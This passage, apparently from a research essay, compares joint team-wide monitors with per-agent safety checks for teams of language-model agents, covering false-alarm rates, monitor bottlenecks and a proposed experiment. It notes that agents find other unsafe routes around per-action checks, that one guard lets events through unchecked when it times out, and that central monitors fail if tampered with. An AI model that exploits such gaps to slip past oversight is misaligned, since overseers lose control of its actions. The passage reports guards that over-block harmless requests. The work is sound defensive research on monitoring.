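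The system layer catches harm that the local layer misses. On a benchmark in which bad instructions spread between agents, local checks alone left the rate of successful attacks almost unchanged (23.8%, compared with 24.0% without a guard). Adding the charters' rules on message content halved it to 12.0%. Kachuee and colleagues publish only attack rates for these partial versions, so we don't know how much harmless work is lost to each layer. The content rules blocked at least one harmless document request, treating it as a request for too much data although it contained only permitted fields.

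*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a joint check. It uses one model to translate a written policy into logical rules before the team starts. One rule might be that "the content is sensitive" and "the action publishes it" must not both be true. While the team works, a four-part guard monitors every message and action. The first part updates a shared record of which statements are true, the second tests the rules against that record, the third keeps a risk score for each agent, and the fourth decides whether to allow the step. Facts from different agents can therefore combine to trigger a rule.

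On harmless variants of the tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark, QuadSentinel raised false alarms in 2.3% of cases, compared with 3.9% to 5.2% for three other methods. If each of the benchmark's 176 tasks has a harmless variant, the difference is three to five tasks. The comparison is also uneven, because two of those three methods seem to have guarded a single language model, whereas QuadSentinel guarded a team.

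Yang and colleagues also tested partial versions of the system. In the full system, a stronger model reviews every decision to block. Removing this review raised false alarms from 2.3% to 34.1%, even though the guard could still see the whole team. Checking every statement in the record at each step, instead of only the most relevant ones, raised false alarms to 7.4%. Seeing the whole team is therefore not enough to protect harmless work, and the quality of the final judgement can matter far more than the choice of guard.

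A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee that agents finish their tasks either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and highlights one of agents that carry out transactions. In that study, a check stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax and caution that the evidence comes from a single study. The problem arises because the check judges one action at a time, and a joint check could have the same flaw. Shields partly avoid it by looking ahead.

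### What a joint monitor costs

Supporters of per-agent checks can reply that a monitor for the whole team becomes a bottleneck and a single point of failure. The published systems provide some evidence of both problems.

On AgentHarm, QuadSentinel added 3,550 seconds to 10,699 seconds of agent work and nearly doubled token use. If one copy of the guard handles one event at a time, it is busy for a quarter of a team's running time. Four such teams would occupy it fully, and a fifth would make all of them wait. Extra copies would remove the queue for unconnected teams. Within one large team, the copies would also have to keep a shared record of facts up to date, which brings back some of the coordination that per-agent checks avoid.

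An overloaded monitor must either hold up work or let it through unchecked. MAS-Guard's tests allowed 45 seconds for each event. When the time runs out, the system cancels the remaining checks and lets the event pass, which preserves capability but makes the system less safe. When the software for South Australian homes failed, it instead fell back to a low export limit, giving up some capability to stay safe.

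Central oversight has its own risks. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of agent teams, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe that a local observer can miss behaviour that spans several agents. A broader observer can detect more, but it concentrates sensitive information and control, and everyone has to trust it. MAS-Guard and QuadSentinel assume that nobody has tampered with their central parts. If someone has, every agent loses its protection at once, whereas a broken per-agent check exposes the team to one unchecked agent.

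The sharing agents in Patil and colleagues' experiment offer a compromise. They shared their histories of questions and answers but kept their tables private, and no central monitor made the decision. But each voting agent must judge every question, so the work of checking grows with the team. And because a single vote blocks an answer, one faulty agent that always votes no could stop all the team's work.

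### Teamwork as an upper limit on the loss

However badly separate checks fit a task, a team can fall back on letting one agent do everything. Suppose the designer allows every other agent only to stay idle, and allows the chosen agent any action that is safe while the others are idle. If idling is always possible, this is a sound set of per-agent checks. Write V<sub>solo</sub> for the best value that one agent can reach in this way. The best separate checks are at least as good, so

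V<sub>joint</sub> − V<sub>sep</sub> ≤ V<sub>joint</sub> − V<sub>solo</sub>.

The right-hand side is the value of teamwork, or how much better the best safe team performs than the best safe agent working alone. If the team could complete 60% of its tasks under a joint check and one agent could complete 50% alone, checking each agent separately can lower the completion rate by at most 10 percentage points.

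At the narrow bridge with private gains, the loss reaches this limit because, without messages, separate permissions can do no better than one agent chosen in advance. In other cases, the loss is far below the limit. Ten agents working on unrelated files may finish ten times as much as one agent in the same time, but checking them separately loses nothing because no agent's choice affects what is safe for another.

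The limit is useful only if one agent could do the job alone. In Patil and colleagues' scenarios, no agent can answer the question alone because each holds only one table. V<sub>solo</sub> is therefore zero, and the limit doesn't rule out losing all the value. The same is true when agents belong to different companies that won't pool their data. Within one company, the designer could often give a single agent all the tools and files, and its monitor would see every step of the work. That removes the problem of separate checking, but it gives one agent broad access, and the work may take longer.

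To apply the limit, researchers have to run a single agent with the team's combined tools on the same tasks. They also have to allow for poor coordination. If a team does worse than one agent because its members misunderstand each other, the team's measured advantage is smaller than the true value of teamwork and can't serve as an upper limit.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies, and apparently no other published experiment, enforces the same team-wide rule both jointly and per agent on the same tasks. Patil and colleagues come closest, but their methods blocked different shares of sensitive combinations. The *SoK* survey by Yang and colleagues, which audits 44 evaluations and benchmarks, lists isolating the effects of interaction between agents as an open problem. It recommends comparing each system with a version that lacks the relevant connection between agents.

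A suitable experiment would start with a rule that an ordinary program can check exactly, such as a limit on the team's total spending. The same agents would then do the same tasks under four conditions:

| Condition | What the check sees |
|---|---|
| No limit | nothing |
| Joint check | every agent's proposed spending, before anyone pays |
| Fixed shares | one agent's spending and its share of the budget |
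| Transferable shares | the same, plus short messages that move unused shares |

The last three conditions never allow overspending, so any difference in completed work between them is a difference in capability at equal safety. Researchers could separate that difference from the agents' own mistakes by using distributed constraint optimisation problems small enough for a computer to find the best solution. Terrarium, a test environment for teams of language-model agents, has constraint problems with known optima that could be used. Researchers could then calculate V<sub>joint</sub> and V<sub>sep</sub> exactly and see how far the agents fall short of each.

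The earlier calculations for shared budgets suggest that equal fixed shares lose fairly little if extra money brings diminishing returns, and much more if one agent could use the whole budget equally well. Transferable shares should recover most of the loss if the agents transfer them quickly enough and report their needs honestly. Language-model agents might do better than these calculations suggest, for example by postponing work until money is available, or worse, for example by hoarding their shares.

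A second round would use language-model monitors instead of the program, and a rule that needs judgement, such as a ban on revealing private facts. The refusals of the joint and separate monitors would be comparable only if both caught the same share of violations. Both would use the same model, so that a difference in judgement between models isn't mistaken for an effect of the architecture.

The experiment would need more tasks than most of the studies above used. Detecting a drop from 60% to 55% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,500 tasks per condition if each condition uses different tasks, and fewer if both use the same ones. With around 100 scenarios, as in Patil and colleagues' test, a loss of that size would usually go unnoticed.
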